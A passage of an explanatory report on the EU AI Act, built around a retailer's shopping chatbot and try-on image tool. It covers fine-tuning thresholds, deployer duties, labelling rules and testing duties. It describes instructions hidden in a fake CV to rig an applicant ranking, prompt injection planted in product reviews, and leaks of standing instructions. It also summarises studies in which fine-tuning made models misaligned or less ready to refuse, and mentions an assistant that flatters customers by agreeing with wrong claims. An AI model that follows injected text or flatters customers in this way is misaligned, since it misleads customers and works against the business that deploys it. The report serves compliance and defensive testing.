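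Even at 1,000 tokens per example, this training set would come to 6 million tokens, about a seventeenth of what the retailer uses. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, and in a larger model by training a minimal set of added parameters. In their improved versions, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, though the models remained almost entirely coherent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers largely reversed the effect by training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples.

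These experiments don't show that the retailer's assistant would turn hostile. In the most dramatic ones, the researchers deliberately used bad training data and asked some questions that were likely to reveal the problem. Polite chats about returns resemble the harmless data in the 2023 study, which had a smaller effect. But in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained models on harmless data and found that the measured loss of safety varied surprisingly with seemingly trivial details of the set-up. So the retailer can't assume that its own fine-tune is harmless because somebody else's similar one was.

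A loss of refusals probably would not make the retailer a model provider even under the Commission's underlying test, which is based on changes in generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A model that stops refusing a request was usually already able to answer it, so its capabilities have hardly changed. Systemic risk, as the Act defines it, is specific to the most advanced models. A company could therefore remove nearly all of an ordinary model's refusals without clearly meeting any of the three criteria.

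The position is different for a model with systemic risk, where weaker refusals could well increase that risk significantly. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer has to deal with small fine-tunes of such a model. The Commission justifies placing duties on the modifier above the threshold by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should consider them in its own risk assessment, although the Commission does not say so explicitly.

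### Compute or behaviour?

The Commission set the threshold so high partly because it did not think every modification should create a new provider. It cited the EU's general guide to product rules, under which only important changes to a product make it a new one. A modification above the threshold is also likely to have used a lot of data, which makes a copyright policy and a public summary of that data worthwhile. Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas testing behaviour requires a finished model.

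The Commission chose a relative threshold to ensure equal treatment. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute in a larger model, so modifications of large models would reach a fixed FLOP threshold much sooner than similar modifications of small ones.

The European Commission also had an economic motive, as it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson noted that many businesses in the EU don't develop general-purpose models of their own.

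Endal and colleagues object that the threshold may miss changes that take little compute but substantially alter a model's risks. They also doubt that companies can reliably estimate the original model's training compute without the developer's help, a problem the substitute thresholds only partly solve. The experiments support the first objection. Besides fine-tuning, a company can delete some of a model's parameters or store them with less precision, and either can affect behaviour with little or no further training.

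Another option is to compare the behaviour of the original and modified models directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes two ways to do this.

The first is to measure both models' abilities in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If a fine-tune raised one score by 0.5, lowered another by 0.2 and left the other two unchanged, the distance would be 0.7. Adding the differences would stop a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large change into several small ones, so long as the regulator always compared the result with the original model.

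The second is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and measure how often they agree, after correcting for the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.9 and expected agreement is 0.6, the similarity is 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the score fell below some threshold.

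Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because the Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of their abilities. But this method would largely miss the damage seen in the experiments, since a model can retain its knowledge while refusing fewer requests. The researchers acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave the measurement of tendencies to future work. The second method could detect a loss of refusals if the questions tested for it, but its results depend heavily on which questions the regulator chooses. The researchers set no threshold for either method because they regard that as a policy decision.

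So behaviour is the better thing to measure, but nobody has yet turned it into a rule that a retailer could apply. Such a rule would also achieve less than the critics might hope. If a lower threshold made the retailer the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, the retailer would have to describe its training data and adopt a copyright policy, but it would not have to restore the refusals. The case for a behavioural test is much stronger for models with systemic risk, because their providers have to reduce the risks as well as document the model.

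### What still binds a company under the line

A company whose fine-tuning stays below the compute threshold is still responsible for its product. CMS concludes that a company offering a chatbot under its own brand after modest fine-tuning is only the provider of an AI system. The retailer is in the same position, so the rules on the AI notice, the machine-readable mark, AI literacy and banned practices still apply to it. If the retailer fine-tunes a finished high-risk system bought from someone else, the separate test of substantial modification applies, which has no compute threshold.

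Compliance with the ban on abusive sexual images depends on whether the system that customers use, including any fine-tuned model, has reasonable safeguards. Suppose an image model reliably refused to undress the person in a photograph, but sometimes complied after a retailer fine-tuned it on pictures of its swimwear range. The retailer could hardly rely on the original model's refusals as its safeguard, even though the fine-tuning took negligible compute.

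The Commission's guidelines also cover only the AI Act. Old customer chats usually contain names, addresses and complaints, so the retailer needs a lawful basis under data protection law to train on them, however little compute the training uses.

It is less clear who is responsible for the documentation. The law firm Orrick's article *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not address who must ensure compliance after someone modifies a general-purpose model. The developer must keep its documentation up to date, but it may know nothing about a fine-tune the retailer ran on its own servers, and the retailer has no duty to document the model if the fine-tune stays below the threshold. The developer's documentation may then not match how the model in the retailer's assistant behaves.

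Endal and colleagues describe two ways for companies to deal with the uncertainty. A cautious company documents every modification as though the model rules applied, while a pragmatic one does so only if the change clearly affects the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold. The cautious approach seems better for the retailer, because keeping the records would take little work. The retailer would need to note which version of the model it started from, what data it added and how the model's answers changed. It could also ask the developer to agree in the contract who tests the modified model.

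## Which duties does the Act place on deployers by name?

The AI Act names deployers in only a few of its duties, and the most demanding ones apply only to high-risk systems. A company that uses any other AI system must help its staff understand AI and, in some situations, tell people that AI is involved. No article gives deployers a general duty to test a system for misuse, filter its output or take reports of illegal content.

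| Article | What the deployer must do | Which deployers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Take measures to support AI literacy | All | 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 50(3) | Tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use | Those that use such systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Those that make them with AI | 2 August 2026 |
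| 26 | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep logs, inform people | Those that use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III |
| 27 | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected, on request | Those that use most Annex III systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

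The bans in Article 5, including the new one on non-consensual sexual images, also bind deployers, but they only forbid certain uses. Under Article 4a, the European Union's 2026 amendment also newly allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The legislature added that this creates no obligation to look for bias, so deployers in general may decide whether to do this kind of testing.

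### AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, contains the only positive duty that applies to every deployer, whatever its system does. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislature explained in recital 8 that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

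Suppose the retailer trains its customer-service team for an afternoon, and one employee still believes the assistant can't make mistakes. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether the team's knowledge was sufficient, although the company had to ensure this only "to their best extent". Now the authority can ask only whether the training was a genuine measure that suited the staff and the system. A retailer that does nothing still breaks the rule.

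The duty also covers people who operate or use AI on the company's behalf, such as freelancers who answer the chats that the assistant passes on. It doesn't cover customers, though the company must consider the people on whom it uses the system. The retailer probably has to teach its customer-service team that the assistant may invent a returns policy, and teach more to whoever writes the assistant's standing instructions. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

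Staff often use AI tools that their employer never chose. *Deployer obligations* (2026), published on the compliance website AI Act Register Pilot, says that a company is the deployer of an assistant that three employees use without authorisation. That is doubtful, because the Commission understands authority over a system as responsibility for the decision to deploy it, and the company made no such decision. A manager who knows about the use and lets it continue has arguably made that decision. The retailer can avoid the argument by telling its staff which tools they may use, which is also a sensible AI literacy measure.

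### Article 50, by role

Article 50 splits its transparency duties between providers and deployers. *AI Transparency*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, covers the two groups in separate briefings and describes a deployer as "the downstream operator rather than the developer". The retailer is both a provider and a deployer, so both sets of duties apply to it.

| Duty | Who must act | Where it affects the retailer |
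|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | The chat assistant |
| Mark output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Provider | Try-on pictures and the assistant's longer answers |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Only if it adds such a function |
| Visibly label deepfakes | Deployer | Some AI-generated product pictures and models |
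| Visibly label certain published texts | Deployer | Unreviewed AI text on subjects such as sustainability |

Most of the detail comes from the Commission's guidelines, but on 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they would become applicable once the Commission had formally adopted them in all languages. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but offers no Romanian version, so it isn't certain that they have been adopted in all languages. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their primary reference.

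### What the provider must do

The provider must design a conversational system so that people learn, no later than their first interaction with it, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission considers one prominent notice at the start enough in most cases. It does not accept a sentence in the terms and conditions or a general line such as "Services on this website use AI". It also considers the word "assistant" too ambiguous on its own, so "Hello, I'm Clara, your shopping assistant" would not meet the requirement.

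The provider needs no notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt" for the audience the provider can expect. A shop's website is open to children and elderly people, and the Commission gives helpdesk chatbots as an example of systems that still need the notice. The retailer therefore can't argue that everybody recognises a chatbot by now.

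The Commission also expects repeated reminders in riskier situations, including complaints handling. The opening notice should be enough if the retailer's assistant only answers questions about sizes, but the retailer should probably repeat the notice when the assistant negotiates a refund with an angry customer. The assistant must also disclose that it is AI whenever a customer asks.

Many shops mix human and automated replies. The Commission doesn't require a notice if an employee is the customer's main contact and properly reviews the AI-written draft before sending it. It isn't enough that an employee could have intervened.

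The provider must mark generated or altered content in a machine-readable way, for example with a watermark or file metadata, and make available a means of detecting the mark. Article 50(2) requires the provider's technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. For the try-on function, robustness means that the mark should still be detectable after ordinary changes, such as cropping or compressing a picture.

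The Act exempts standard editing and alterations that aren't substantial. Correcting the brightness of a customer's photograph is exempt, but adding a coat to the customer in the photograph almost certainly isn't, since the Commission requires marks when a system inserts objects that change the meaning of a picture or alters a person's body shape.

The duty also covers text, so it applies to the chat assistant. A paragraph in which the assistant compares two coats needs a mark, but a one-word answer or a size chart copied from the catalogue doesn't. Text is harder to mark than pictures because the metadata is lost when someone copies the words. The Commission doesn't expect providers to use techniques that aren't yet available, but it judges feasibility objectively, so a small retailer can't cite its limited skills. It can cite the cost of a solution, which the Act considers separately.

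The retailer may rely on marks that the model's developer adds, but it must be able to show that the marks comply. It should check that its own processing, such as resizing the try-on pictures for the website, doesn't remove them.

If the try-on function showed only a live image that nobody could save or share, the retailer might not need to mark it. A download button would rule this out, because the Commission's exemption covers only content that people consume immediately. The exemption also requires that marking isn't feasible and that users know AI generates what they see.

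### What the deployer must do

#### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

A deployer must tell people if it exposes them to a system that infers their emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. The same applies to systems that use biometric data to assign people to categories, such as age groups. The deployer only has to tell people that the system is operating, though data protection law may require it to explain why.

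This rule doesn't cover the chat assistant if it only detects annoyance from the words a customer types, because typed words as such aren't biometric data. It would cover a telephone version that detected anger in the customer's voice. That version would also be high-risk from December 2027, like all emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban.

The try-on function comes closer to biometric categorisation because it has to analyse the customer's body. The Act's definition excludes categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Recital 16 gives a nearly identical example of an ancillary feature: filters on online marketplaces that categorise facial or body features so that shoppers can preview a product on themselves. If the retailer also used the photographs to guess customers' ages and choose advertisements for them,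 it could hardly call that necessary for the preview, and would have to tell them.

#### Deepfakes

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an image, video or sound recording that AI has generated or altered, that resembles a real person, object, place or event, and that someone could mistake for authentic or truthful. The deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered the content. People must be able to see or hear this disclosure without a special tool, so the machine-readable mark doesn't satisfy the duty.

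The European Commission also applies the word "deepfake" to advertising. It counts an AI-generated product picture as a deepfake if the picture can mislead people about the real product, for instance by making it look better than it is. A real product against an AI-generated background isn't a deepfake as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the product. A retailer can therefore place a photograph of a real coat in an invented Paris street without labelling the picture. If the retailer also generates the coat with an image model, and the fabric looks heavier and glossier than the real coat's, it must label the picture. It may also be breaking consumer law, even with the label.

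The retailer's duty is less clear if it replaces its photographic models with realistic people who don't exist. The article refers to "existing persons", which the Commission interprets to include anyone who could plausibly exist, including realistic AI-generated personas. This interpretation serves the purpose of the rule, because an invented customer who praises a coat can deceive as well as a forged celebrity can. But it stretches the wording a good deal, and the Court of Justice could reject it. Until the Court rules, the retailer would be wise to label such pictures, particularly if they show how a garment fits.

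The try-on pictures show a real person in a coat they may never have worn. The customer who requested the picture knows this, and the Commission considers what the audience expects, so the picture is probably not a deepfake when only the customer sees it. If the retailer published the same picture in an advertisement, strangers would probably take it for a photograph, and the retailer would have to label it. A customer who posts it on social media for private reasons doesn't have to label it, though the retailer's machine-readable mark should still be in the file.

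The Act has a lighter rule for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, whose label must not spoil their display or enjoyment. Ordinary advertising will seldom qualify. One of the Commission's examples of content that doesn't qualify is a video in which a synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product and only shows its functions.

The Commission also expects deployers to take proportionate steps, such as contracts with distribution partners, to make sure that labels reach the final audience. If the retailer supplies pictures to an online marketplace, it should require the marketplace to keep the labels. The retailer doesn't have to label deepfakes that it generated before 2 August 2026.

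#### Texts on matters of public interest

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The chat assistant's answers don't count as published, because only the customer who asked can see them. The Commission also excludes advertising and product descriptions, unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An AI-written description of a coat's cut and colour therefore needs no label, but a paragraph about how little water its cotton takes to grow may well need one.

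The retailer can omit this label if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts; checking only the spelling isn't enough. The retailer loses the exception if it then has an AI system substantively rewrite the approved text.

### The code of practice on marking and labelling

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, published in June 2026, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. The Commission and the Board have assessed it as adequate. It has one section for providers and another for deployers, and a company can sign either or both.

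About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November there were 266, according to the European Commission's signatory page (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the one for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Signatories of the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Lufthansa, Bulgari and the German fashion retailer Breuninger signed as deployers.

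Signing the code mainly changes how authorities supervise a company. They focus on whether a signatory follows the code, and may count this in its favour when they set a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission calls the code a "legally certain" route, which somewhat overstates the limited legal effect of such codes.

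The code may also require more than the law does. Faegre Drinker summarises it as generally requiring several layers of machine-readable marking, whereas the Commission's guidelines accept a single technique if it meets all the legal criteria. The retailer's easiest course is probably to choose an image model whose developer has signed the provider section, then decide whether to sign for its own labels. The code doesn't cover the chatbot notice or the notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Companies can choose their own measures for those, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms.

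### A high-risk case: ranking job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for ten warehouse jobs. The retailer gives its assistant the job description and the CVs, and the assistant scores each applicant and returns a ranked list. The personnel department interviews the top 30.

Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to the same format might qualify, although its provider would still have to document its assessment that the exemption applies and register the system. Software that ranks candidates can't qualify, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their likely performance at work.

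The assistant runs on a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classification, whether a general-purpose system is high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. The retailer presents its assistant only as a shopping aid, so the assistant doesn't become a recruitment system when a customer uses it to improve a CV. But when the retailer uses it to rank job applicants, the retailer gives it a new purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. The duties below apply to the retailer as deployer. They would be its only high-risk duties if it had bought a recruitment tool and used it as intended.

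#### Instructions and human oversight

Article 26, which Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces verbatim, first requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. If a vendor states that its tool works only for applications in German, the retailer must not use it for French ones. For its own assistant, the retailer must write the instructions as provider and follow them as deployer.

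The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Assigning a junior recruiter who receives the top 30 names and has no time to look at the other 370 applications would hardly satisfy this. The overseer needs to understand why the ranking might be wrong and be able to overrule it. This duty is much stricter than the amended Article 4, which doesn't require the retailer to guarantee any level of AI literacy among its staff in general.

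#### Input data

To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. "Relevant" is easier to apply to a single CV than "representative", which fits a whole set of data better. The retailer may know what some of the applicants have bought from its shop, but those purchases have no bearing on warehouse work, so it should keep them out of the ranking.

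#### Monitoring and suspension

The deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer that sees a possible risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using the system and inform the provider, the distributor and the authority without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents, which needn't involve physical harm because they include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

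Suppose after two months the personnel department notices that nearly everyone with a career break, most of them women, ends up near the bottom of the list. The retailer then has good reason to think the ranking discriminates. It must suspend the ranking while it looks for a fix, and it must notify the authority.

Monitoring is the closest Article 26 comes to a testing duty. The deployer must watch the system in normal use and react to what it finds, but it doesn't have to attack the system, for example by hiding instructions to the model in a fake CV to see whether the fake applicant is ranked at the top. The incident rule requires the deployer to report incidents to others, but not to accept complaints from the public.

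#### Logs

High-risk systems must record events automatically. A deployer that controls those logs must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the retailer ranks applicants on 10 January 2028, it must keep the logs until at least 10 July 2028. It may want to keep them longer in case a rejected applicant sues, but data protection law limits how long it can hold personal data without a good reason. If a vendor runs the tool and is the only one with access to the logs, this duty doesn't apply to the retailer.

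#### Informing workers and applicants

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The warehouse applicants aren't the retailer's workers yet, so this rule would matter more if the retailer also ranked its existing staff for promotion. A separate paragraph covers the applicants by requiring deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The retailer must tell the applicants even though its personnel department chooses whom to hire.

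Article 50 alone wouldn't achieve this. Applicants who only send in a CV never interact with the assistant, so the provider doesn't have to give them the chatbot notice. If the assistant also interviewed them by chat, the provider would have to give that notice, and the European Commission allows a company to combine the two pieces of information in one notice.

A rejected applicant may also be able to ask the deployer for an explanation. Article 86 gives people this right when the deployer has based a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, so telling applicants only how the system ranked them would hardly be enough.

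Article 26 also requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities and to use the provider's information in any impact assessment that data protection law requires. Public authorities have to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, but a private retailer does not.

### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights?

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This duty applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services such as education or healthcare, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. Other companies have this duty only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

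The retailer therefore doesn't need such an assessment to rank applicants, but it does need one if it uses AI to decide which customers may pay in instalments. This is slightly strange, since losing a job opportunity can hurt a person more than having to pay in full upfront. The retailer may still need a data protection impact assessment for the ranking, which covers some of the same issues.

A deployer that falls under Article 27 must describe:

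- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer;
- how it will organise human oversight;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

The deployer must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act for products on the market. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases but must update information that is no longer correct. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also refer to its data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts, and the AI Office's planned template may allow for such references.

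The deployer rules come closest to a procedure for taking reports where they mention complaint mechanisms. But that provision applies only to the few deployers that need the assessment, and it concerns people harmed by a high-risk system. A customer who received an illegal picture from the try-on function couldn't rely on it.

### Before and after December 2027

Articles 26 and 27 don't apply to hiring or credit scoring until 2 December 2027. A retailer that ranks job applicants in spring 2027 still has to comply with Article 4, any relevant part of Article 50 and the Act's bans, as well as data protection and anti-discrimination law. The Act doesn't yet require it to appoint a competent overseer or tell applicants about the ranking.

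Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. Under recital 39 of the amendment, once a company has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model also get the exemption for older systems, as long as the design stays the same. In the original Act, this exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers (Springlex, 2024). So it seems the retailer could buy an unchanged older recruitment tool in 2029 without having to follow Article 26.

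The exemption doesn't cover Article 50. If the older tool interviewed applicants by chat, its provider would still have to make sure applicants knew they were talking to a machine.

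## Must the company test its product against misuse and attack?

The AI Act does not require adversarial testing of an ordinary public chatbot. It explicitly requires such testing only from developers of models with systemic risk, though providers of high-risk systems must also test them and make them resistant to attack. Neither rule covers the retailer's chat assistant or try-on function, but the ban on abusive sexual images makes the try-on function hard to offer lawfully without testing it first.

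### The most advanced models

Under Article 55(1)(a) (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that providers should do this particularly before first placing the model on the market, and that their obligations are the same whether they supply the model alone or inside a product.

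The safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this one sentence of law into a procedure. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that Article 55 covers. In the chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

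- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions;
- loss of human control over the model.

Signatories must add any other systemic risks they identify. They can test models using question sets, simulations, red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but some testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the developer is worried about. They must also check whether safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, including by fine-tuning.

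Well before release, the developer runs lighter, often automated tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of compute. It must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and another when later developments require it to update its report to the AI Office. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Under the Code, testers should have a relevant PhD, three years' experience in the field or something comparable. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The developer's own staff must test the model, and so must independent outsiders, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer couldn't find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*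 (2025) summarises these exceptions and compares the rule with the practice of eight developers.

Outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. The Code requires "adequate" access and gives examples, such as a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but does not specify how much is enough in a particular case. After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

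### High-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the duty to test falls on the system's provider, starting in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Under *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The provider must also estimate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

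Article 9 doesn't mention adversarial testing and is slightly unclear on how much the provider must do about misuse. One paragraph requires measures only against the risks of intended use, while a later one refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated. For deliberate attacks, Article 15 largely answers this question. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail.

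The two articles together amount to a duty to test against attack. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in its section of the Act, including resistance to attack. If the retailer used its own assistant to rank job applicants, it would have to test, as provider, whether text hidden in a CV can push an applicant to the top of the list.

Neither article specifies how much resistance is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55 on this subject. Article 15 relies on benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage for measuring accuracy and robustness. Under a new paragraph that the amendment added to Article 42, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions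 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices.

### An ordinary public chatbot

No other article requires the shop assistant's provider to test it against misuse and attack. Article 50 comes closest, because the provider has to check that its machine-readable marks are robust, but that check doesn't cover what users can talk the assistant into. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall outside all the risk categories, so their providers would have even fewer duties than a chatbot's provider.

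Quite possibly, neither company in the chain has to carry out adversarial testing. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission classifies the model as having systemic risk anyway, its developer must document the tests it has run but doesn't have to run adversarial ones. The retailer doesn't have to run adversarial tests on the assistant either.

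The bans in Article 5 apply to every system and are an indirect reason to test. The legislature expects a provider's safeguards against abusive sexual images to work "demonstrably", and the retailer could hardly demonstrate this without having tried to get such an image out of its try-on function. The European Commission also writes that, for AI agents, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require safeguards in the design. If the retailer's assistant starts to act for customers, the retailer has reason to test for manipulation and exploitation too.

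Testing an image function for this purpose carries its own legal risks. The ban on sexual images of adults covers identifiable people who haven't consented, so it is safest to test with photographs of adults who don't exist. Asking employees to volunteer is worse, because consent must be freely given and they may find it hard to refuse their employer.

Producing sexual material involving children is normally a crime, even if the child is entirely synthetic. The EU explains in recital 13 of the amendment that the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check a system's compliance. But the exception in the binding text depends on whether national law provides a defence for acts that are not "without right". A shop shouldn't rely on the exception without legal advice. It can safely test whether, when a customer has chosen swimwear, the function rejects a child's photograph before generating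 any picture.

### What the developer must hand over

The retailer could save itself a lot of work if it knew what the model's developer had already tested, but the European Commission's *Article 53* gives it less information than it might expect. The developer must prepare one set of documents on the training and testing process and the evaluation results, which it provides to the AI Office and national authorities on request. It must also prepare a set for companies that build the model into their products, and make it available without waiting for a request.

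The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum content of the documents for those companies. They must describe:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of systems it can be built into;
- the acceptable use policy, licence and release date;
- the architecture, number of parameters, and format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- what is technically necessary to integrate the model;
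- the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type and origin.

The list entitles the retailer to learn what kind of data the developer used to test the model, but not the test results.

The retailer can arguably ask for more. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the documents to give system providers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and to enable them to comply with their own obligations, and Annex XII lists only the minimum contents. If the developer's tests showed that an image model often undresses people in photographs, that is surely a limitation the retailer needs to know about to comply with the ban. The developer could reply that the article protects its trade secrets. A summary of known weaknesses would probably satisfy both sides, but no court has decided the point.

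Developers that have signed the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) commit to giving relevant information to companies that integrate their models and to answering justified requests for more, normally within 14 days. A retailer with a specific question about failures should therefore put it in writing. If it uses an open-source model without systemic risk, it may have nobody to ask, because Article 53(2) exempts the developers of such models from preparing either set of documents.

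Many developers publish test results anyway, in reports called system cards. These are useful for choosing a model, but the retailer should check which version the developer tested, because the developer's own chatbot often has filters and instructions that are absent when other firms use the same model through the API.

### What the product adds

The retailer couldn't answer its own question from even complete test results, because the Code's four risks have little to do with a shop. A model that refuses to help make a nerve agent may still promise a refund the shop doesn't offer. Samwald and colleagues require developers to test models in conditions that match their expected use, including the software and tools around them, but only to assess systemic risk. They state that the chapter applies to models, not systems.

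The retailer's standing instructions change the assistant's behaviour and may conflict with the model's training. An assistant instructed to keep customers happy above all else may agree with a customer who wrongly insists that the returns period is a year. The instructions can also leak, which is a problem if they contain a discount code.

Connecting the assistant to data gives other people a way to influence it. When a customer asks about a coat, the software finds the product page and its reviews and adds them to the model's input. The model can't always distinguish information from instructions, so a sentence planted in a review may change its answer. This is called indirect prompt injection. The model's developer has never seen the shop's catalogue, so it couldn't have tested for such injections there.

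Harmless documents can affect safety too. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 language models, with and without a search function that supplied relevant documents. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without the documents to 9.2% with them. They found that even a safe model with safe documents could give unsafe answers, and that some existing methods for attacking models without documents worked less well when documents were added. A company therefore can't reuse a list of attacks written for the model alone and treat the result as a test of its product. The models are now old, and the percentages don't predict how a current one would behave. But the comparison isolates the effect of a set-up like the retailer's, because the model stayed the same.

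A mistake can do more harm when the assistant can look up orders or issue refunds, because it can expose a customer's address or cost the shop money instead of just producing a bad answer. If the retailer has fine-tuned the model, the developer tested a version that the shop no longer uses, and fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the training data is harmless.

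The product can also be safer than the model. An assistant that can access only one customer's orders cannot reveal another customer's, whatever the user asks. Tests of the model alone won't show this either.

### A proportionate test of the assistant

Before testing, the retailer should list what could go wrong in its own shop and decide how much failure it would tolerate. Setting limits first is a good rule borrowed from Article 9, since a company that sets them after testing will be tempted to fit them to the results. The limits below are illustrations, because the law gives no figures for a product like this.

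| Possible failure | Test | Limit set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals another customer's order | Testers ask for it in many different ways | No case in 300 attempts |
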